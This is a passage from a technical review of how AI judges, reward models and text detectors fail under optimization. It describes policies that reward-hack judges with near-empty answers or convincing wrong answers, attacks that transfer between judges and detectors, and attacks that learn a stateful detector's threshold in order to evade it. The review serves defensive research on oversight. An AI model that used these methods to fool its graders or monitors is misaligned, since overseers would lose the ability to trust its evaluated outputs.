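| Ordinary | 5% | 5% | 50% | 0.47 |
| All convincing | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Unconvincing, with a quirk that A rewards | 100% | 0% | 0% | Undefined |

The same two judges can therefore share half their errors or none, depending on what the adversary finds. Even the correlation on optimized outputs can be misleading, because in the second row it falls to zero while B's false approval rate rises tenfold.

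Real judges' errors change under attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compares safety judges' verdicts with 6,642 human-verified labels and finds that the judges' performance often drops to near chance on outputs produced by attacks. Earlier studies had reported high agreement between safety judges and people.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) compared how several judges rated a model's answers before and after the model was optimized against one of them. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered grade-school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without a reference answer, and then trained on its verdicts. The required answer format left no room for written reasoning, which kept its accuracy at about 20%. Zhou then had other models, which were not retrained, judge its wrong answers from before and after training.

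| Judge | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (used in training) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, Gemma and Llama all approve | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Every judge became easier to fool, so the training exploited more than a quirk of the 4-billion-parameter judge. But the increase was much smaller for Llama than for the others, and the judges already shared many errors before any optimization.

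If the three judges in the last row had erred independently, all three would have approved 24% of the wrong answers before training and 47% after it. The actual rates were 20 and 8 percentage points higher. More wrong answers passed all three judges after training, even though their errors looked more independent when measured by this excess alone. Roughly the same thing happens in the invented example when the adversary makes everything convincing. The table comes from the mildest of three training runs. On average across the runs, all three judges approved 65% of the wrong answers after training.

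The ban on written reasoning matters a lot here. When the policies could reason in writing, they solved 76% to 88% of the problems before training, and the judge's approval rate ended only 9 to 13 points above their accuracy.

### What separate training leaves in common

"Trained separately" can mean several things, and each leaves the judges with something in common.

| What differs | What the judges may still share |
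|---|---|
| Random seed | The training data, the recipe and often the starting weights |
| Fine-tuning data | The pretrained model, with whatever it learned from web text |
| Pretrained model | Much of the same web text, and public collections of human preferences |
| Developer | All of that, plus training text written by the same leading models, and similar judging prompts |

Lyu and colleagues found, with the verifier that accepted a lone punctuation mark, that fine-tuning alone can make two judges behave surprisingly differently. Yet judges from different developers can be more alike than expected. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models,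 so a defender could have picked them as independent judges and in effect had only one.

### Correlated errors on ordinary tasks

That pair is extreme, but Kim and colleagues found shared errors almost everywhere. They examined the answers that 349 models gave to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and that 71 models gave to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% of the time on Helm. Choosing at random among the wrong options would have given 13% and 33%.

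A judge with no reference answer will approve a wrong answer that it would have given itself, so shared mistakes lead to false approvals. When the researchers used one model's answers to grade the others, the grades overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company.

Company and architecture explain only a small part of the agreement. In a regression on the Hugging Face data, sharing a company raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. Models of average accuracy that shared neither still agreed about 40% of the time. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after controlling for a shared company.

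These comparisons with random choice probably exaggerate how much of the shared error is due to training. One wrong option is often more plausible than the others, and any competent model might choose it, whatever its training data. If the answer key contains a mistake, the most accurate models will all be marked wrong on that question.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar different models' mistakes are. Their measure corrects for chance in the same way as Krippendorff's alpha in the previous section, but bases the chance level on the two models' accuracy. This adjustment is needed because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. The measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model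 assigns to every option. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and harder questions explained little of it.

Their judges also gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, marked 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. The Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%. Across nine judges, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it received was 0.35 to 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

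Both studies cover models from early 2025 or before. Two studies from 2026 measured judges directly and summarized the result as an effective number of independent judges,

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 over 1,000 items, with pairs ranging from 0.16 to 0.60, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independence predicts fewer than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds an average of 0.21 among ten open models that compared pairs of answers, equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Using judges from different model families, with different prompt styles or different training seeds, did not eliminate the shared errors.

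If false approvals had the same correlations, two judges that each approved 5% of bad outputs would have a transfer rate of 25% to 42%. This estimate is rough because these studies count errors of every kind and none of the outputs came from an attack.

### Near-empty answers that fool many judges

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a shared weakness by accident. During a training run, the model they were training stopped solving problems and wrote only stock opening phrases. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, had the reference answers but still rewarded these phrases. The researchers then submitted ten near-empty answers to 12 judges on five sets of questions. Some were just a blank space or a punctuation mark, and others were phrases that introduced a solution without giving one. The table shows how often six of the judges approved each of two such answers,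 as a percentage of questions.

| Answer | Questions | GPT-4o | GPT-o1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3 70B | General-Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank space | Grade-school | 35.9 | 17.2 | 14.8 | 89.0 | 88.5 | 53.4 |
| Promise to solve the problem | Grade-school | 53.6 | 37.3 | 6.4 | 90.8 | 86.6 | 0.4 |
| Blank space | Competition | 3.9 | 0.4 | 56.2 | 17.9 | 95.1 | 50.5 |
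| Promise to solve the problem | Competition | 15.3 | 0.9 | 47.7 | 76.7 | 61.0 | 4.0 |

Judges from several developers share the general weakness, but they differ in how often each input fools them. A blank space fooled GPT-4o more often than Claude on grade-school problems and far less often on competition problems. General-Verifier, a model trained to check answers, often accepted a blank but almost never accepted a promise. The paper's text gives a rate of up to 35% for GPT-4o, but that covers only blanks and punctuation, and GPT-4o's worst rate overall was 53.6%. The table also doesn't show whether two judges made mistakes on the same questions, which is what the transfer rate measures.

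Some of the similarity may come from the prompt, because all the general-purpose judges received the same one. It contained the question, the reference answer and the submitted answer. When Zhao and colleagues left out the question, Qwen2.5-72B's average approval rate fell from 87.6% to zero on the grade-school problems. On a set of general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the prompt can't be the whole explanation.

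The researchers also trained a judge to resist near-empty answers. They had GPT-4o-mini write worked answers to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled those sentences as incorrect answers. They added these examples to 160,000 graded answers and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set. The new judge, Master-RM-7B, approved the near-empty answers 0.1% of the time on average, and approved no single one on more than 2.9% of the questions in any set. Its chance-corrected agreement with human graders was 0.90, the same as GPT-4o's.

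Most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples. Qwen2.5-7B approved 12.6% of the near-empty answers before any fine-tuning, and a judge trained only on the 160,000 graded answers approved 1.1%. The three judges share a pretrained model, yet their approval rates differ by a factor of more than 100.

### Text optimized against one detector

A detector of machine-written text is also a judge, since it approves a text by classifying it as human-written. In *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) trained copies of Llama 2 7B, each against a different detector, and tested the resulting texts on all the detectors. They show transfer in both directions between each pair of detectors, which studies of other judges rarely do.

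Six of the detectors were open. Two are RoBERTa classifiers trained on examples of human and machine text. Two others, log probability and log rank, measure how predictable a text is to a language model. The last two, DetectGPT and DetectLLM, measure how much that predictability changes after slight rephrasing. The table gives each detector's AUC for telling machine text from human text, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and a lower figure means a more successful attack.

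| Detector tested | No attack | Attack on RoBERTa-large | Attack on log probability | Attack on DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Log probability | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Log rank | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| DetectGPT | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| DetectLLM | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.54 |

Attacks transferred well between detectors that work in similar ways and much less well between the others. Transfer also depended on the direction. The attack on RoBERTa-large slightly weakened the log-probability detector, but the attack on that detector did not affect RoBERTa-large.

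Commercial detectors showed the same pattern. Originality uses a model similar to RoBERTa-large, and the attack on RoBERTa-large cut its score from 0.99 to 0.69. Sapling's score hardly changed, and GPTZero's rose from 0.57 to 0.63.

Nicks and colleagues suggest that attacks transfer better from detectors that are harder to beat, because those detectors rely on features that any accurate detector would use. Log probability fits this idea, since it was easy to beat and the attack on it transferred poorly. But DetectGPT was also easy to beat, and the attack on it had the best median result across the six open detectors. The researchers left DetectGPT out of their plot as an outlier, but with so few detectors, one exception is a serious problem for the theory.

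Llama 2 is out of date, but later work found the same mixture. *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025) describes training that shifted two models' writing style and lowered the average performance of a pool of detectors by 5 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model and the kind of text. This suggests that those detectors depend on similar surface cues. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (2025) reports that a detector can still recognize such texts if it uses finer features of style, like those that distinguish one human author from another. An attack that fools the usual judges may therefore fail against a judge that relies on different evidence.

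### Where transfer fails

The most thorough negative result concerns models that take both images and text. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 of these models. They used the attacked model's weights to adjust each image, trying to make the model answer harmful requests.

The images always worked on the model they were made for but barely transferred to any other. Transfer did not improve when two models shared a vision component or language model. Images made to attack eight models at once fooled all eight but no model outside the group, although a similar approach had worked on image classifiers.

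The attacks transferred only between nearly identical models. The researchers tested four models that started from the same weights and differed only in whether their training included extra data. An image made to attack one of them raised the harmfulness score of the others' answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% for the attacked model. An image made to attack a model after one pass through its training data had almost no effect on the same model after three passes. The researchers got strong transfer only by attacking eight models closely related to the target together, and even this failed when the target had gone through an extra stage of training.

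These models were not acting as judges, and making a model write a harmful answer may be harder than changing a score. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026) reports that images altered to mislead a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge also misled GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three specialized evaluation systems. Schaeffer and colleagues said they were not claiming that such attacks were impossible, and the newer result is more relevant to judges.

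Text judges respond differently to identical attacks, which is the best evidence that attacks can fail to transfer between them. In the audit of seven judges described earlier, the newest resisted almost all the flaws that fooled the weakest. A shared loophole can therefore disappear within about a year.

*Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested fifty attack variants on eight systems: Jev (a safety judge from TypeSafe AI), five GPT and GLM models, and two small classifiers. A false claim about training examples made Llama Guard 3 miss 62% of the phishing emails it had previously caught. Forged text got 19% to 29% of such emails past Jev. Jev resisted attacks better on tasks with a clear rule to check.

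### Explanations for shared errors

An influential explanation of transfer comes from image recognition. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that small image alterations fool networks by using patterns that predict the right label but are brittle and meaningless to people. Networks trained only on altered images went on to classify ordinary photographs well, as *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts. If a network can learn to recognize real cats from pictures of dogs that were altered to make another network label them "cat", the alterations must contain real information about cats. Any network trained on similar photographs is likely to learn the same patterns, and an attack that uses them will transfer.

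*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points out that some attacks use no such pattern. It calls them adversarial bugs, and they exploit blind spots in one network's weights. Nothing in the data would lead a separately trained network to have the same blind spots, so these attacks should not transfer.

The distinction fits much of the evidence on judges. A fluent, well-organized answer is more likely to be correct than one that is neither, so most judges probably learn to reward those qualities, and Zhou's convincing wrong answers fooled them all to some degree. People notice these qualities too, unlike the patterns in images. Judges based on language models are also trained to follow instructions. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* reports that hidden-instruction attacks succeeded 50.5% to 62.6% of the time when transferred between open judges.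 The account doesn't fit near-empty answers, however, because a blank space is not evidence that a solution is correct.

Transfer may also reflect how weak the target is, regardless of what it shares with the surrogate. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, identified the target's own vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity as the two main factors across a range of classifiers. Zhou's results fit the first factor, since the five judges rank in the same order by how many wrong answers they approved before training and after it. Gemma, from another developer, ended with a higher false approval rate than the judge used in training, probably because it was so lenient to begin with. A defender choosing a second judge should therefore check that judge's own false approval rate before considering how closely it is related to the first.

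The role of common training data is harder to test because few developers publish what they use. A flaw doesn't always spread through distillation, though that is the most obvious route. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-72B graded the 160,000 answers used to train a new judge. Qwen2.5-72B approved 66.8% of near-empty answers on average, while the new judge approved 1.1%. It learned Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts on ordinary answers but not its flaw, much like the imitators in the previous section when they learned only from scores.

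Judges can also share errors because they check answers in the same way. When Zhou's Qwen judge was asked to recompute the solution while checking an answer, it still approved 71.9% of wrong answers. That fell to 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the submitted one. This method works only if the judge can solve the problem, as it usually could here. In such cases, one model working in two different ways can be a better check on itself than two models from different developers that both read a finished answer and decide whether it looks right.

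## Limiting queries and feedback

A defender can also restrict access to the judge without changing the judge itself, by limiting how many outputs each user can submit and how much feedback each submission gets.

### What a rate limit bounds

A rate limit caps how many queries an account can make in a given period, and therefore caps n in the resubmission formula, 1 − (1 − f)^n. The table assumes independent attempts and a limit of 100 queries a day.

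| False approval rate (f) | Chance of success in 100 queries | Chance of success in 1,000 queries | Time until success is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | Almost 100% | Less than a day |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | 7 days |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | 1.9 years |

A query limit delays an attacker in proportion to how rare the judge's false approvals are, so it does almost nothing for judges as lenient as the small ones in Wang's study. A lifetime cap, such as three submissions per paper, is stronger than a daily limit because it bounds the attacker's total chance of success instead of just delaying success.

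The formula applies only to an adversary who learns nothing from failed attempts. In the earlier example of the essay with ten choices of wording, a limit of 100 queries would usually stop an adversary who guessed, but never one who saw the scores.

### How much each answer reveals

A series of k yes-or-no verdicts can come out in at most 2^k ways. An adversary with a fixed strategy ends up with one final output for each of these, so the verdicts let it choose among at most 2^k outputs.

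A theorem in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015), applied to judges, limits how much an adversary can gain from seeing verdicts. Suppose the adversary is unsure which bad outputs the judge approves, and any output it could pick in advance has at most a β chance of approval. Then the output it picks after k approve-or-reject verdicts has at most a 2^k × β chance. The proof adds up the chances over all possible sequences of verdicts.

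If β is one in a million, the adversary's chance is still at most 0.1% after ten verdicts, but after twenty the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. A score from 0 to 9 has ten possible values, so the bound reaches 100% after six scores. With scores to five decimal places, two are enough. A written critique can reveal more than any score. These figures are for the best conceivable adversary, and real ones need many more queries.

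The guarantee is much stronger if the judge rarely approves an output. Dwork and colleagues' SparseValidate algorithm gives one-bit answers and stops after a set number of positive ones. A judge that answered 1,000 queries but closed the account after three approvals could produce about 167 million different sequences of verdicts, fewer than 28 unrestricted verdicts could produce. The limit on approvals would stop an adversary who starts from a sound essay and adds one flaw at a time, because that method needs repeated approvals.

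Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, measure the average leak instead. Let T be the hidden fact that the attacker wants to learn and Z what a reply shows. The mutual information I(Z;T) is the average number of bits by which one reply reduces the attacker's uncertainty about T. Their bound on the number of queries is

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I_max

where ε is the chance of failure the attacker will tolerate and I_max is the largest leak from any single query. The attacker may base each query on earlier replies. The derivation assumes that T stays fixed, and that each reply depends only on the query, T and fresh randomness.

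The researchers tested this on seven language models with attacks that extracted hidden instructions, obtained harmful answers or recovered deliberately erased text. Attacks took about 1,000 queries when the model showed only its answer, about 100 when it also showed the probability of each token, and a few dozen when it showed its reasoning. For attacks that adapted to the replies, halving the estimated leak roughly doubled the number of queries needed. None of the targets was a judge, but a judge's scores and written critiques correspond closely to the probabilities and reasoning. The result fits the earlier finding that attacks on imitators transferred only when the imitators had learned from the target's reasoning.

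As stated, however, the bound can't be right in general. If T is the result of a coin toss and a reply reveals it exactly, one query is enough for certainty, but the formula gives a minimum of ten queries for ε = 0.1%. The paper also has a sound version for an attacker who must pick out one of K equally likely possibilities:

N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂K − 1) / I

With a million possibilities, one bit per query and ε = 1%, this gives at least 19 queries. The simpler formula is still a reasonable rule of thumb when each reply is weak, noisy evidence.

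A system that leaks little on average can also occasionally leak a lot, as Dwork and colleagues point out. For example, a system that reveals all of a 20-bit secret in one reply out of 20, and nothing in the rest, leaks one bit per query on average, but a single query gives an attacker a 5% chance of learning the whole secret. If no reply could reveal more than one bit, a single query would at most double the attacker's one-in-a-million chance of guessing it.

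### Lessons from reused test sets

Machine-learning competitions have a similar problem. Contestants submit predictions for a hidden test set, see their scores, and submit again. Eventually they may fit the quirks of that test set instead of getting better at the task.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that uses no machine learning. A contestant submits k random lists of yes-or-no answers, keeps the lists that score above 50%, and then submits the majority answer to each question from those lists. Each kept list matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. With n hidden answers, the final score exceeds the true accuracy by an amount that grows as √(k/n). For 4,000 hidden answers and 1,000 submissions, a rough calculation gives a score of about 61%, although the contestant would still get only 50%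 on new questions.

Kaggle, which hosts such competitions, rounded scores to five decimal places. This gave no protection, because rounding must be coarser than about 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points here, to hide the small advantages the attack collects.

Blum and Hardt's alternative, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a margin of 0.05 allows only about 20 improvements, however many submissions there are. By the paper's formula, everything a contestant sees over 1,000 submissions fits into about 360 bits, compared with up to 16,600 bits if scores are reported to five decimal places. Over k submissions, the worst-case error grows with the cube root of log k instead of with √k.

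The Ladder does little harm to honest contestants. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition using a version that sets its own margin, and only a few of the top ten places changed. The contestants had hardly overfitted, so the replay couldn't show how well the Ladder prevents overfitting. To test that, Blum and Hardt ran their own attack, which inflated the Ladder's scores only slightly.

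Dwork and colleagues' Thresholdout algorithm compares a result on the analyst's own training data with the result on a hidden holdout set. If the two are close, it returns the training result, so the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ, it returns the holdout result with random noise added. It stops answering after it has returned a set number of these noisy results.

One test of Thresholdout used 10,000 random variables and random labels, where no method can be more than 50% accurate. When an analyst used an ordinary holdout set to choose 500 variables and then checked the result on the same set, the reported accuracy was over 63%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within a few points of the true accuracy.

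These methods only partly carry over to judges. They prevent people from exploiting accidents of a particular sample, but a loophole in a judge works on fresh data too. The verifier that accepted a lone punctuation mark, for example, would also accept it on new problems. The Ladder would even report the gain from such a loophole promptly, because the gain is large. The methods should work better against an adversary that accumulates many small gains, for example through a series of stylistic edits.

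Prior knowledge of attacks weakens these limits further. An adversary with a list of the 15 attacks in RobustJudge needs only 15 submissions to try them all. If the judge adds noise to its scores, the adversary can easily average it out over repeated queries. Doubling the noise quadruples the number of queries needed to detect a given difference, but it also doubles the noise in the single score that an honest user receives. A judge could return the same noisy score whenever it receives the same text, but the adversary could then get a new score by changing a comma.

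### Choosing among private variants

A developer can also select among whole models instead of individual outputs. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking members of the public to choose between two anonymous answers. Although the judges are people, a developer can still submit many variants and keep the one that ranks highest.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test variants privately and publish only the score they preferred. They identified 27 private variants from Meta in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but they also tested the effect of this practice directly.

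In the paper's test, two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance easily explains the gap, but a developer could still gain rank by publishing only the higher score. If the margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, and some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality. The paper reports inconsistent gains from selection in its simulations, with about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another.

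Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting each company to, for example, three private variants at a time. Publishing every score seems more important, because a company could still test 27 variants in nine batches under that limit. If every score is public, readers can see how many attempts a company made and discount its best score accordingly.

Each variant also gives its developer real users' questions. When the researchers ran three variants instead of one, they collected 19.4% of prompts, up from 5.9%. In a separate experiment, they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark with similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefits on other tasks were limited. An operator who restricts only the scores therefore still lets developers collect useful questions.

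### Detecting runs of similar queries

An adversary searching for a successful attack often submits many small variations of one output, but a rate limit treats these like any other queries. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed storing past queries to detect this pattern. If new queries are too similar to stored ones, the system can ban the account or refuse to answer.

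The early version kept a separate history for each account, so an adversary could defeat it by opening more accounts. Blacklight, a later detector for images, kept one history for all users and refused any query that closely resembled an earlier one. In its developers' tests, every standard attack failed. Blacklight cleared its history once a day, but the developers estimated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years for the fastest successful attack.

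In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) then designed attacks for these detectors. The attacks first send test queries and learn from the refusals how similar two queries can be before the detector reacts. They then search using queries just different enough to get through. Against the strongest detector, the success rate rose from nearly zero to nearly 100%, and the attacks were about as successful against the other three. The researchers also tried modifying the detectors, but the attacks still usually succeeded.

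Three of the four detectors were built for images and the fourth for malware. Text judges may be harder to protect with such detectors, because an adversary can have a language model rewrite the whole text between submissions. This kind of search worked best in RobustJudge.

A stricter detector also refuses more honest users. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) proved in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that reducing these false alarms lowers the upper bound on how many attack queries a detector can catch. The bound also falls as the adversary spreads its queries further apart. Their simplest model assumes that honest queries differ widely from one another, which is reasonable for photographs from unrelated users. But people who use a judge often revise a draft and submit it again, which looks just like an attacker's search,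 so the trade-off is probably worse for judges.

### What honest users lose

A small cap on attempts can do honest users very little harm. Suppose a judge approves good outputs 90% of the time and bad ones 0.1% of the time, with independent errors on each call. Three attempts raise these figures to 99.9% and 0.3%, so the second and third attempts mostly benefit honest users. But if the judge consistently rejects a good output, resubmitting it won't help. Its author has to revise it, and a rejection without an explanation doesn't show what to change.

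The right restriction therefore depends on what people use the judge for. A student who wants to improve an essay needs a detailed critique but perhaps only a few submissions. A programmer whose software submits hundreds of patches a day may need only a yes or no for each. Some honest users will want hundreds of detailed critiques, which is also what helps an adversary most.

### Many accounts, surrogates and training

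An adversary can multiply any per-account limit by opening more accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that, for the Ladder to keep its accuracy against such an adversary, the test set has to grow in proportion to the number of accounts. If the test set stays the same size, eight accounts double the error bound. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, which removes the assumption that every contestant has a single account.

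Hooda and colleagues mention a defence that forced attackers to open up to 65 accounts to copy one model. Opening that many is trivial if each account requires only an email address, but requiring a verified identity would make it a serious obstacle. A fee for each query works however many accounts an attacker opens, though honest users pay it too. A query limit shared by all users also works, but an attacker could use up everyone's allowance.

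An adversary who attacks a surrogate and submits once never reaches the limit. The attack's chance of success is the transfer rate from the surrogate to the target, which query limits don't affect. Limits can still make it harder to build an imitator. At 1,000 queries a day, collecting the 164,000 labels used in the gpt-oss-120b experiment would take 164 days with one account, or about two and a half days with 65. An adversary who uses an existing open model needs no labels. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* acknowledged this weakness and proposed combining detection with defences against transfer.

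Query limits help least when the adversary is a policy in training, because the developer has to give it thousands of scores. Wang's smaller policy was exploiting its judges within a few thousand scored answers, but even the full control run did not detectably improve it. A limit low enough to prevent the exploitation would have left the policy little chance to learn anything useful.

Coarser feedback doesn't solve this either. Lyu and colleagues' judges returned only one-bit verdicts, and policies still learned to exploit some of the judges. With 256 verdicts at every step, the 2^k guarantee is useless after the first step. A developer can limit queries by stopping training early, but the judge's scores can't show when to stop because they keep rising after true quality starts to fall.

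## Combining and hardening judges

To reduce a judge's errors, which query limits leave unchanged, a defender can combine several judges into an ensemble or harden one judge by training it on outputs that fooled it.

### Rules for combining judges

An ensemble can combine its judges' scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. If the judges return verdicts instead, the ensemble can approve an output by majority vote or only when the judges are unanimous.

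Suppose three judges score outputs out of ten, and an output needs at least 6 to pass. A bad output scores 10, 4 and 4 because the first judge has a flaw. A good output scores 10, 10 and 4 because the third judge underrates it.

| Rule | Bad output (10, 4, 4) | Good output (10, 10, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6, approved | 8, approved |
| Minimum | 4, rejected | 4, rejected |
| Mean minus half the variance | 2, rejected | 4, rejected |
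| Majority | 1 of 3, rejected | 2 of 3, approved |
| Unanimity | 1 of 3, rejected | 2 of 3, rejected |

The mean reduces independent noise in both directions, but one judge's very large error can still get a bad output approved. The minimum and unanimity block any bad output that at least one judge rejects, but they also reject more good outputs. The penalty reduces false approvals when one judge overrates an output, but it also rejects some good outputs that one judge underrates. A majority vote reduces both kinds of error if the judges are usually right and err independently, but it fails when two of the three share a flaw.

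### The effect of one shared flaw

Suppose each of the three judges approves 5% of bad outputs and independently rejects 5% of good ones. If their false approvals are also independent, all three approve only 0.0125% of bad outputs (0.05³). But if 40% of each judge's false approvals come from one flaw that all three share, that flaw alone gets 2% of bad outputs past every judge.

| Rule | Bad outputs approved, independent errors | Bad outputs approved, shared flaw | Good outputs rejected |
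|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Majority of three | 0.7% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Unanimity of three | 0.0125% | 2.0% | 14% |

If the judges' errors are independent, requiring unanimity approves far fewer bad outputs than requiring a majority. With the shared flaw, unanimity approves only slightly fewer, and it still rejects about 20 times as many good outputs. Adding judges with the same flaw can't bring the false approval rate below 2%, while a unanimous panel of ten would reject 40% of good outputs. The false approval rates are for ordinary bad outputs, and an adversary who knows the shared flaw gets past all the judges every time.

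### Early experiments with reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment, but with ensembles of judges. A 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the ground truth, and the main judges had 44 million parameters. The five judges in each ensemble were trained on the same data from the same pretrained model, and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting values of the final layer. In one version, the researchers flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

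When ensembles selected the best of up to 12,500 answers, the final true quality was about 30% higher than with the average single judge, and about 75% higher when the labels were noisy. True quality never declined when the ensemble used the minimum score or the disagreement penalty, but it did decline with the mean score when the labels were noisy.

Policy training was harder to make safe. Over 3,000 steps, taking the judges' lowest score or penalizing their disagreement reduced the decline, but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single judge needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the policy's final quality.

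Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less optimistic conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which changed the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per size and task.

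The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they differed much more on outputs that one of them had selected by best-of-n. Models that shared the selecting model's pretraining tended to overrate these outputs, while models with different pretraining gave them significantly lower scores.

The researchers therefore compared two kinds of ensemble, each averaging the scores of five judges. Summaries of Reddit posts selected by judges with different pretraining beat the original model's summaries 90% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The rate was 87.3% for judges that differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for a single judge.

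Different pretraining probably helps because preference data trains a judge to score familiar outputs but doesn't determine how it scores unfamiliar ones. Those scores depend on what the judge learned in pretraining, so judges built on the same pretrained model tend to make the same mistakes. Consistent with this, *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one reward model with three output layers worked about as well as three separately fine-tuned models, which suggests that separate fine-tuning added little useful variety.

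Taking the minimum or median of reward models can also mislead, because their scores may not be directly comparable. Training on comparisons determines only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for that prompt doesn't affect the training loss. If each judge has a different constant, the minimum may just be the score from the judge with the lowest constant. Eisenstein and colleagues corrected for this by adding a training term that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

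Even the ensembles whose members had different pretraining shared flaws that a policy could exploit. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's assistant answers were lists, compared with about 8% of those in the preference data. Its Reddit summaries doubled in length. In a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, the policy learned to write short summaries with few numbers. Policies trained against individual members developed similar habits. Disagreement between judges gives some warning near the boundary between good and bad outputs, but far from the training data all the judges can be wrong in the same direction.

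The two studies differ partly because of what each could detect. Like the experiment it repeated, Coste and colleagues' study would have missed any flaw that the judges shared with the ground-truth model. Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human preferences and looked for odd patterns in the outputs. They also used a second evaluator, PaLM 2, which was not trained on the preference data and detected more decline than their larger reward model did.

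Later work with more varied judges found the same limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on the average approval of four language models from different developers. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose at first, then fell while the average approval kept rising. A stricter ensemble might have delayed the decline, because one of the four judges was the policy itself and averaging is the rule most exposed to a single bad judge.

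### How many votes a panel is worth

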